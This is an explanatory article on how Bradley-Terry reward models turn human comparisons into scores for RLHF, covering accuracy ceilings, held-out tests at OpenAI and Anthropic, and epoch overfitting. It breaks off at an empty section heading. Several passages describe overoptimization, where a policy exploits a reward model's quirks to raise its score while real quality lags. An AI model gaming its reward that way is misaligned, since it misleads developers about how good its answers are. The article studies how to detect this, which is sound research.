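# How well Bradley-Terry reward models stand in for human preferences

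## How a Bradley-Terry reward model turns comparisons into scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on preference data, which are records of which answer a labeler (the person choosing) picked from two or more answers to the same prompt. They then use the model's scores in place of further human judgments. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models that became famous with the release of ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common kind of reward model is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. The formula gives each answer a single score and assumes that the chance of one answer beating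 another depends only on the difference between their scores. How well these scores can replace asking people depends on what the comparisons record and how developers use the scores.

### Why people compare and a model scores

People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one. The statistician Ralph Bradley came to paired comparisons through taste tests, where "no natural measuring scale is available" and tasters tire quickly, so it helps to give them few samples at a time (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). Similarly, a rater may have no idea whether a written answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

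A reward model does the scoring because people are too slow and expensive to provide all the feedback that training needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors typically needed three to five seconds per comparison, but the learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so using a person as the reward throughout would have been "prohibitively expensive". Instead, the team fitted a reward function to the comparisons and trained the systems on its scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions.

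### The formula and the training loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength. The chance that A wins a comparison with B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score s, which turns the ratio into a difference:

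P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the probability of the recorded choice is the logistic function of s(chosen) − s(rejected). Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives the quantity that training pushes down, the loss:

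loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))

Zhao calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Here the outcome is whether the labeler chose A, and the input is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. From the difference of 1.0, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B. The slope of the loss equals one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so unexpected choices change the scores more. Here the slope is 0.73 for a choice of B and 0.27 for a choice of A. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.9 instead, the predicted probability of A falls to 52.5%, close to chance, and the loss is 0.64 for a choice of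 A or 0.74 for a choice of B.

Preference data seldom contain enough comparisons to estimate each answer's strength from its own results, as a sports league can for its teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between language models. There, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. An answer in preference data typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate strengths requires on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models instead use a neural network to predict each answer's score from features of its text. A. Springall had already extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1973 to predict strengths from a weighted sum of features. The score of any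 one answer is therefore mostly a generalization from labelers' choices between other answers.

### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues also set out what the formula takes for granted about labelers. Every answer has one fixed value, the same for everyone. Each labeler perceives that value with a personal error and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. (Normally distributed errors lead to a rival model, which L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In practice the two usually fit almost identically, according to Hamilton and colleagues.)

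The model therefore treats disagreement as noise around a common scale, even when a population is divided into groups with opposed tastes. An example from the 1952 paper, which Bradley reprints, shows how this can go wrong. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, the other chose it in 7 of 10, and the pooled data showed no significant difference between the diets.

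The formula also rules out cycles, because odds multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The formula assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same whether a labeler sees the two alone or beside a third answer, a condition psychologists call Luce's Choice Axiom.

The basic model doesn't allow for ties either. Bradley describes later versions that add a parameter for ties, and others that account for the effect of presenting one item first, but builders of reward models have also used simpler fixes. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the person could not compare. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept ties in the published data for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, but left them out of training.

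The formula implies that the error rate falls toward zero as the gap between two items grows, but real people make mistakes at some constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. Where it failed, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. That exception could matter for AI answers, since one answer may contain a refusal or a joke that the other lacks. Bradley's test of fit compares predicted with observed frequencies for each pair, so it needs many judgments of the same pair. The HelpSteer3 team collected three to five per pair, which is a lot for preference data but far too few to test a single pair this way.

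### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Zhao proves more generally that any amount added to the scores cancels out of the formula if it depends only on the prompt. The zero point for each prompt is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the scores in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

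If an answer to a medical question scores 2.0 and a poem scores 1.5, that does not show that people would like the medical answer more, because no labeler compared the two. The neural network may well produce sensible-looking score levels across prompts, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt never test those levels. They do not test absolute quality either, since the less bad of two bad answers still earns the higher score. Labelers usually compare answers to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues argue for asking them to compare answers to different prompts, which would give the scores a common zero point.

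### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. It ignores the size of the difference between the scores. A pair scored 2.0 and 1.0 and a pair scored 2.0 and 1.9 each count as one success or one failure, although the model clearly favors one answer in the first pair and barely does in the second.

Validation accuracy is accuracy on comparisons kept out of the reward model's training. It is hard to interpret without knowing what the developers held out. Christiano and colleagues averaged several predictors and held out about 37% of the comparisons for each one. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their Reddit posts, so the prompts were new to the model as well. A stricter test would use new labelers, or answers from a system that contributed nothing to the training data. A reward model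 that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be, so 100% is not a sensible target. If the 73% in the example is exactly right, no model's expected accuracy on such pairs can exceed 73%. Two labelers choosing independently would pick the same answer only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A model's accuracy can therefore exceed this agreement rate without showing superhuman judgment. Agreement can be modest even in a carefully run project. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, yet labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

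A reward model is well calibrated when the preference probabilities it predicts match the observed frequencies. Among all pairs with a prediction of 73%, people should choose the favored answer about 73% of the time. A model can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, because multiplying every score by ten leaves its accuracy unchanged but turns a 73% prediction into 99.995%.

### Three uses of a score

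In RLHF the score is a training signal. The policy, which is the language model that developers are training, writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

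The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far those answers have moved from the starting policy's. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting model. In the ideal solution, which Zhao derives, the policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the odds of producing A over B rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The size of a score difference, including any error in it, can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

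In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so poor calibration does no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of optimization does not strictly require the Bradley-Terry model and that an ordinary classifier that ranks answers correctly would do as well.

The most demanding use of the scores is to evaluate a finished system by averaging its scores over a set of prompts and treating the result as a measure of how much people would like it. The average then replaces a human study, and several of the difficulties above apply. When two systems are compared, the arbitrary zero points cancel only if both systems answer the same prompts.

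Even on the same prompts, the system with the higher average score may not be the one people would choose more often. Suppose system A scores 0.5 higher than system B on nine prompts and 6 lower on the tenth. A's average score is 0.15 lower, yet the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose A's answer 56% of the time.

A finished system may also write answers unlike any that labelers compared, especially if its developers trained it on the same score. Enough of that training can raise the score while the quality it stands for falls, a problem called overoptimization. Zhao advises judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure. Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons for their main result. Labelers preferred summaries from a small policy trained with human feedback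 to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without human feedback.

### Scalar reward models in 2026

Bradley-Terry reward models return only a number, but generative reward models write a critique of the answers before giving a verdict or a score. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained both kinds on the full HelpSteer3 data. The Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, while the generative model scored 82.7% and 75.1%. The best Bradley-Terry models used only parts of the data and reached 82.4% and 73.7%, still below the best generative models' 84.2% and 75.1%. Averaging 32 critiques per judgment raised the top generative results to 85.5% and 78.6%.

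The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds started from different language models. The benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can tell a correct answer from a flawed one, which is only part of what people care about. Still, these results are evidence against the claim in Lambert's textbook that generative models "tend to be behind" on such evaluations.

A critique can run to hundreds of tokens, and the NVIDIA team estimated that one generative judgment takes more than 100 times as much compute as a scalar score. They considered generative judgments much less practical for RLHF, which needs scores for very large numbers of answers, but useful for small evaluations, where the extra compute matters less.

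A written critique does not guarantee a sound judgment, either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports that developers now mainly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the recorded preference. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. The team compared the models' critiques with human ones and found that typically 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, though the figure was 44% for one small open model. These figures are estimates, because another language model did the comparing. The team's remedy was to reward critiques that resemble what human labelers wrote, which requires more human feedback.

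Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can check the final answer to a math problem or run code against tests, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result as the reward. Lambert describes this as a separate training stage that works alongside RLHF, with RLHF concentrating on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. The NVIDIA team gives the example of whether a story is engaging, which no program can check. For such tasks, developers still need people's choices or a model trained on them.

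## InstructGPT: what the gap between training and validation accuracy shows

A reward model is usually more accurate on the comparisons it trained on than on new ones. The accuracy gap is its training accuracy minus its validation accuracy. A small gap doesn't prove that the model has learned what people like, nor does a large one prove that it has only memorized its data.

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. The reward model was a Bradley-Terry model trained on rankings from about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had learned only those contractors' preferences.

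### The five-group test

The team divided its labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group and with three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4) and those of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9). The gap is 2.8 points, ±1 if the errors in the two figures are independent.

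Ouyang and colleagues do not make clear whether the 72.4% is accuracy on comparisons the reward models had trained on or on held-out ones. In the main text, they describe it as accuracy at predicting "the preferences of labelers in their training set", which could mean either. In an appendix, they call both the 72.4% and the 69.6% "validation accuracies", which suggests they set aside some of the training labelers' comparisons, but they do not describe doing so. The same sentence also gives 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within groups, the reverse of the main text, so its wording is weak evidence.

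If the 72.4% was measured on new comparisons, the 2.8-point drop is the effect of changing labelers. If it was measured on training comparisons, the drop also includes the effect of memorization. Memorizing a comparison should only raise accuracy on it, so changing labelers would account for less than 2.8 points. Either way, moving to the held-out group probably lowered accuracy by no more than three or four points.

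### Who the labelers were

That result is limited to the kind of people OpenAI hired as labelers. OpenAI found them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test based partly on how often they ranked answers the way the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers then wrote detailed instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

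If all 40 contractors contributed comparisons, a held-out group averaged about eight people. These people had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions as the other contractors. The screening reduced the variety of opinion, because candidates who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired. The experiment therefore tested whether the reward model could predict the preferences of new members of the same team, which is much easier than predicting those of the public.

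OpenAI also hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors, without screening them, and used none of their work for training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. This comparison tests the policy somewhat more broadly, but it doesn't measure the reward model's accuracy. It was also a fairly easy test, since the training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A reward model could misjudge many close comparisons and still produce a policy that labelers prefer that often.

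### What a test can hold out

Researchers use "held-out" for several kinds of test, which differ in how much of the material is really new to the model.

| What developers hold out | What the model may still have trained on |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The same prompts, the same answers in other pairings, and the same labeler's other choices |
| Prompts | Choices by the same labelers, and other answers from the same language models |
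| Labelers | Answers from the same language models, and possibly the same prompts |
| Answer sources | Possibly the same prompts and choices by the same labelers |

Holding out comparisons alone is the weakest test. Suppose a labeler ranks answer A above B and B above C. If the pairs A–B and B–C go into training and A–C goes into validation, a model can get A–C right by memorizing the other two results. For its ordinary validation set, OpenAI avoided this by splitting the data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both training and validation. The validation set had 17,887 prompts, and the training set had 33,207.

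In the five-group test, the held-out comparisons probably had mostly new prompts as well as new labelers, because most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor. But all the answers came from OpenAI's own models, so a small gap in this test is no evidence about how the reward model would score answers from other sources.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which people compared answers from 21 language models. The strongest predictor of how the reward models behaved was which language model had written an answer. They gave higher scores to the styles of generally popular models, and they did much worse on unseen pairs in which a person had preferred the less popular model's answer. A reward model could therefore do well with new people by relying on familiar styles, and lose that advantage when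 a new language model writes the answers.

### Overfitting within a single pass

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but those pairs carry much less information than 36 unrelated comparisons, because the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so each answer could contribute to as many as eight separate training updates in a single epoch (one full pass through the data). The reward model overfit within one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model tended to overfit when it trained on the data more than once, and that shuffling the pairs similarly repeated answers within a single pass.

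The InstructGPT team fixed the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and averaging the loss over them. Each answer then contributes to only one update, and a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. The method also takes less computation, because the model scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 comparisons. The team reports "much improved" validation accuracy. They still trained the final reward model for only one epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly made the validation loss worse.

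### The ceiling set by disagreement

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and the reward model's accuracy on those labelers was 72.4%. The closeness of these figures does not show that the model learned everything it could from the data.

On any pair, a model's expected accuracy is at most q, the share of labelers who choose the more popular answer, while two independent labelers agree with this probability:

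agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% could come from very different mixes of pairs. For example, if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, then 45.2% of the pairs must be unanimous, because 0.452 + 0.548/2 = 0.726. The best possible model gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, so its accuracy is also 72.6%.

Now suppose that every pair is equally noisy. Solving the formula for q gives a much higher ceiling:

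q = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2 = 0.836

These are the two extremes. The ceiling cannot be below 72.6%, because the chance of agreement on a pair is never greater than q. It cannot be above 83.6% either, because the agreement formula curves upward, so uneven noise produces more agreement than even noise with the same average q. If the 72.4% comes from new comparisons, the reward model could be almost at its ceiling or 11 points short of it. (This assumes that labelers choose independently and that the pairs used to measure agreement resemble those used to measure accuracy.)

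Other data show that accuracy can exceed agreement in practice. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time on the company's dialogue data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary reward model trained on that data was 68% accurate on the test set.

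The noise in that dataset also appears to be very uneven, which would put its ceiling below the equal-noise extreme. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset and sorted validation pairs by how much higher the models scored the recorded choice than the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded choice on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where that choice led by the most, 54.4% of pairs where the two answers scored about the same, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the other answer led by the most. GPT-4 is an imperfect stand-in for more labelers, but these rates are far from what equal noise would produce.

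Training a model on more data or making it larger can show whether it has reached its ceiling. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their model with 6.7 billion parameters was approaching the accuracy of a single human, which is the rate at which one person's choices agree with another's. Even matching that rate would have left room for improvement, unless people disagreed only on comparisons where they were equally likely to choose either option.

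Estimating the ceiling directly requires several labels per pair, which OpenAI mostly did not collect because of the cost. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows how to use such labels, although its task is recognizing emotions. The method splits each item's labelers into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the classifier against the other, so that the ceiling does not fit noise in the labels used for scoring. If a classifier clearly beats the estimated ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning of an underestimated ceiling, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

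### Memorized label noise

The ceiling applies only to labels the model has not trained on. A large enough model can memorize its training labels, including random ones, and reach 100% accuracy on them. At InstructGPT's agreement rate, such a model's training accuracy would exceed its validation accuracy by at least 16.4 points if every pair were equally noisy, and by at least 27.4 points if all the noise came from pairs labeled at random. This would be true even if the model predicted new choices as well as any model could.

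Models can still learn from noisy labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the choice the true scores favored, so even a perfect model would have matched only 66.4% of them. Performance still changed with the amount of data along much the same curve as with noise-free labels, though the fit was slightly looser. This is probably because random errors average out over many comparisons.

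Reward models also don't always memorize the noise in their training data. Wang and colleagues at Fudan trained ten reward models, and the models' average still contradicted the recorded choice on about 25% of the training pairs. The team then trained new models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths whose labels the original models contradicted most had worse-than-chance validation accuracy, and reversing those labels made the data useful. The team calls these pairs incorrect, but some may record the honest choice of a person with unusual tastes. The ten models learned what the majority preferred, so they would contradict such a choice just as they would an accidental click.

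Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual pairs over several epochs. Most pairs soon reached a low loss. Some kept a high loss throughout, and for others the loss fluctuated while the model's predictions stayed close to chance. People also found many of the fluctuating pairs hard to judge. The team then trained reward models on different parts of Anthropic's helpfulness data, used them to train policies, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with reference answers. A reward model trained on a low-loss subset half the size of the full dataset produced a policy that won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%. The policy from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%.

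Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels measure the damage more clearly. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in Skywork, a carefully curated preference dataset, a standard reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 83.9% to 69.4%. With 40% reversed, it fell to 60.6%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder decline on the same benchmark for reward models trained for five epochs, from 84.3% with the original labels to 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the data and training methods differ. Neither experiment repeats the test with a single epoch, so the figures also do not show how much of the loss came from repeated passes.

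Some memorization does not show up in the accuracy gap. Verhoeven's team trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of each dataset and compared the probability they gave to a recorded choice when it was in the training data and when it was not. The difference was largest for easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one answer. If the probability rises from 70% to 95% when a pair is in the training data, accuracy does not change, because the model gets the pair right both times. The loss still falls from 0.36 to 0.05, so training continues to push the two answers' scores further apart. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of the model's capacity, which would be better used on difficult comparisons. The larger score differences can also make the model overconfident, which matters when reinforcement learning uses the size of those differences.

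### Training for more than one epoch

OpenAI's practice of training for one epoch became standard, and some recent projects support it. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters, also did best after one epoch.

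Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs and listed the best for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data. Eight of the 18 had trained for two epochs. This is good evidence that a second epoch need not be harmful, but weaker evidence that it helps, because the team chose the best models by their scores on the benchmark. With three options, about six of the 18 would have had two epochs by chance alone.

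The data may explain part of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues used about 270,000 comparisons labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 80,000 from a curated collection, whereas InstructGPT's labels came from 40 contractors who disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. GPT-4o's choices are probably more consistent than the contractors', which would leave less noise to memorize. Also, the benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick out a correct answer, so a second epoch could improve benchmark results without making the model better at predicting people's choices. The safest course is to test the number of epochs on the data at hand.

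### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons, fit them equally well and still generalize differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the usual kind, which they call explicit, with implicit reward models. An implicit model has no final layer for the score and derives it from the probability that the language model gives to the answer:

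score = β × ln(probability under the model / probability under a reference model)

This is the score behind direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The team trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, using the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same six starting models. The average accuracies were:

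| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same comparisons with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models were clearly better on familiar material and reworded answers, but the implicit models were better on math and code. For both kinds, the gap depended on what changed. The explicit models lost about 9 points when the wording changed and 13 when the subject changed, while the implicit models did better on the new subjects than on their own test set.

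A smaller experiment shows how misleading a gap of zero can be. The team wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts and on new prompts with the same answers. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%. The implicit models almost always preferred the wrong answer, rather than just failing to recognize the new wording.

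Razin and colleagues trace this to how a training step changes the scores of other answers. In an explicit model, the final layer scores an answer from the language model's internal representation of it, so a step raises the score of any answer whose representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. These representations largely capture meaning, so paraphrases of the chosen answer score higher too. In an implicit model, the effect depends on the exact words. Making one wording more probable can make a different wording of the same idea less probable, which lowers its score.

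Some researchers had suggested another explanation, that an implicit model's task is harder because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The team tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Implicit models recognized correct routes in 99.3% of new cases, slightly better than explicit models at 98.0%, but never produced one. This result counts against the explanation, at least for this puzzle.

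### What a gap can justify

A small gap between training and validation accuracy shows that whatever changed between the two made little difference to accuracy. In OpenAI's experiment, the change was in which members of a carefully screened team of contractors had made the choices. The company could probably have hired another group of similar people and trained much the same reward model. The result does not show that the reward model was as accurate as it could be, or that it would suit people unlike the contractors. A small gap alone does not show that a model is accurate, since a model that guesses at random has no gap.

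A large gap between training and validation accuracy is evidence of memorization, but not necessarily of harm. Suppose model A is right on 74% of training comparisons and 73% of new ones, while model B is right on 95% and 77%. Model B predicts new choices better, even though its gap is 18 points and model A's is only one. Developers learn more by watching validation accuracy during training. If it falls while training accuracy rises, memorization is making the model worse at predicting new choices, and they should stop earlier. If it holds steady, the model has probably not become worse overall at ranking new answers, though a rising validation loss would suggest that its scores are becoming overconfident.

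Neither kind of gap shows how well a reward model will perform once a policy trains against it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a set of small reward models trained for five epochs, whose validation losses differed slightly. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

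## Anthropic's split-data test: scoring answers with a second reward model

Validation accuracy cannot show whether a policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates. One way to find out is to train a second reward model, keep it out of the policy's training, and see whether it scores the policy's answers as highly as the first one does.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early split-data test at the AI company Anthropic that scored answers with a second reward model. This model exposed some overoptimization, but it probably missed a good deal too, because its training data came from the same people judging the same kinds of answers.

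### How the test worked

Anthropic's labelers were crowdworkers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They chatted with a language model, and at each turn they saw two possible answers and chose one. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. The test used about 140,000 of these comparisons and had four steps:

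1. The team split the comparisons into two halves.
2. They trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.
3. They trained policies of the same seven sizes by reinforcement learning, using only the train models' scores. In one set of runs, every policy trained against the largest train model. In the other, each policy trained against a train model of its own size.
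4. During training, test models of all seven sizes scored each policy's answers.

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the team first centered each model's scores by subtracting its average on a shared set of several thousand samples. They also penalized KL divergence very lightly. The penalty constant β was 0.001, so even a divergence of 100 nats reduced a policy's reward by only 0.1 points.

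The test works like an ordinary check for overfitting. If the train model's score keeps rising while the test model's score lags behind, the policy is exploiting quirks in the train model's half of the data.

### Where the two scores separated

In every run, the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. Bai and colleagues describe training as quite robust up to about 150,000 samples. Beyond that point, part of the policy's apparent gain existed only on the train model's scale. A lower test score is not necessarily a falling one, however, so the divergence alone doesn't show that the answers were getting worse. (Later experiments with a known gold reward showed that they can.)

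The team also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, while policies of the same sizes scored better when trained against the largest train model. This is reasonable evidence, but the test model closely resembled the largest train model, so it may have inflated the scores of policies trained against that model.

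Bai and colleagues also compared policies of different sizes at the same point in training, and found that scores rose more steeply with policy size when the test model was larger. This is weaker evidence because the steeper rise may only reflect a wider scale. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts people's choices more confidently spreads its scores further apart.

### Calibration and accuracy on better answers

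To measure calibration, the team held out 35% of the comparisons, grouped them by score difference, and checked how often the labeler had chosen the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the Bradley-Terry prediction very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the scores predicted.

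This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of score differences. But the result covers only answers like those in the data. Bai and colleagues say the scores can be trusted only within the range they checked, and training pushes the policy's scores toward the top of that range and then past it.

The reward models were also less accurate at comparing two high-scoring answers. Their accuracy fell as the team raised the minimum score that both answers had to exceed. Accuracy also fell as the language models in the labeling interface improved. The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons of answers from the initial language model, 70% when the answers came from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67% when they came from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

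Even a perfectly calibrated reward model could have this decline in accuracy, because two good answers usually have similar scores and close pairs are harder to predict. If every pair had the same score difference, an accuracy of 74% would correspond to a difference of 1.05 and 67% to a difference of 0.71. Bai and colleagues list two other likely causes: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, and the training data contained few very good answers. As the policy improves, the true differences between its answers shrink, so an error of a given size is more likely to reverse a ranking.

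Anthropic's remedy was to keep collecting data and retraining, roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, labelers compared answers from the latest policies, and the team trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. Because more data would help anyway, the team also compared two reward models trained on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only early answers and the other a mixture of early and recent answers. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data reward model.

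### The gains that labelers saw

Bai and colleagues considered a second reward model a cheaper substitute for a more rigorous test, in which people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. They ran that test on their final policy. Labelers chatted with two versions at once and chose between their answers, and the team converted the choices into Elo ratings. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry scores use the same formula, so the team could also convert the reward model's scores to Elo, with each point of score worth about 174 Elo points.

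Labelers did find that the policy improved significantly during training. But the reward model's scores predicted a much larger improvement. The team considered three explanations:

- **Different conversations.** During training, the reward model scored single answers added to conversations that other models had written. In the human test, the versions under comparison wrote the whole assistant side of the conversation.
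- **Differences that don't add up.** If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that people will choose A over B 88% of the time and A over C 98% of the time. The real preference for A over C may be weaker.
- **Misjudged answers.** The reward model may simply have overrated the policy's answers.

To separate these, the team ran the reward model on the conversations from the human test. Much of the discrepancy disappeared, so the change in conversations had caused much of it. They then recalculated the Elo ratings using only which answer the reward model ranked higher, not the sizes of the scores, but this made no significant difference. The remaining discrepancy therefore most likely comes from answers that the reward model ranked differently than people did.

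A held-out reward model would not have revealed the largest of these problems, because it scores answers to the same prompts as the first model. If those prompts are unlike real conversations, both models' scores are misleading in the same way.

### Errors that two reward models share

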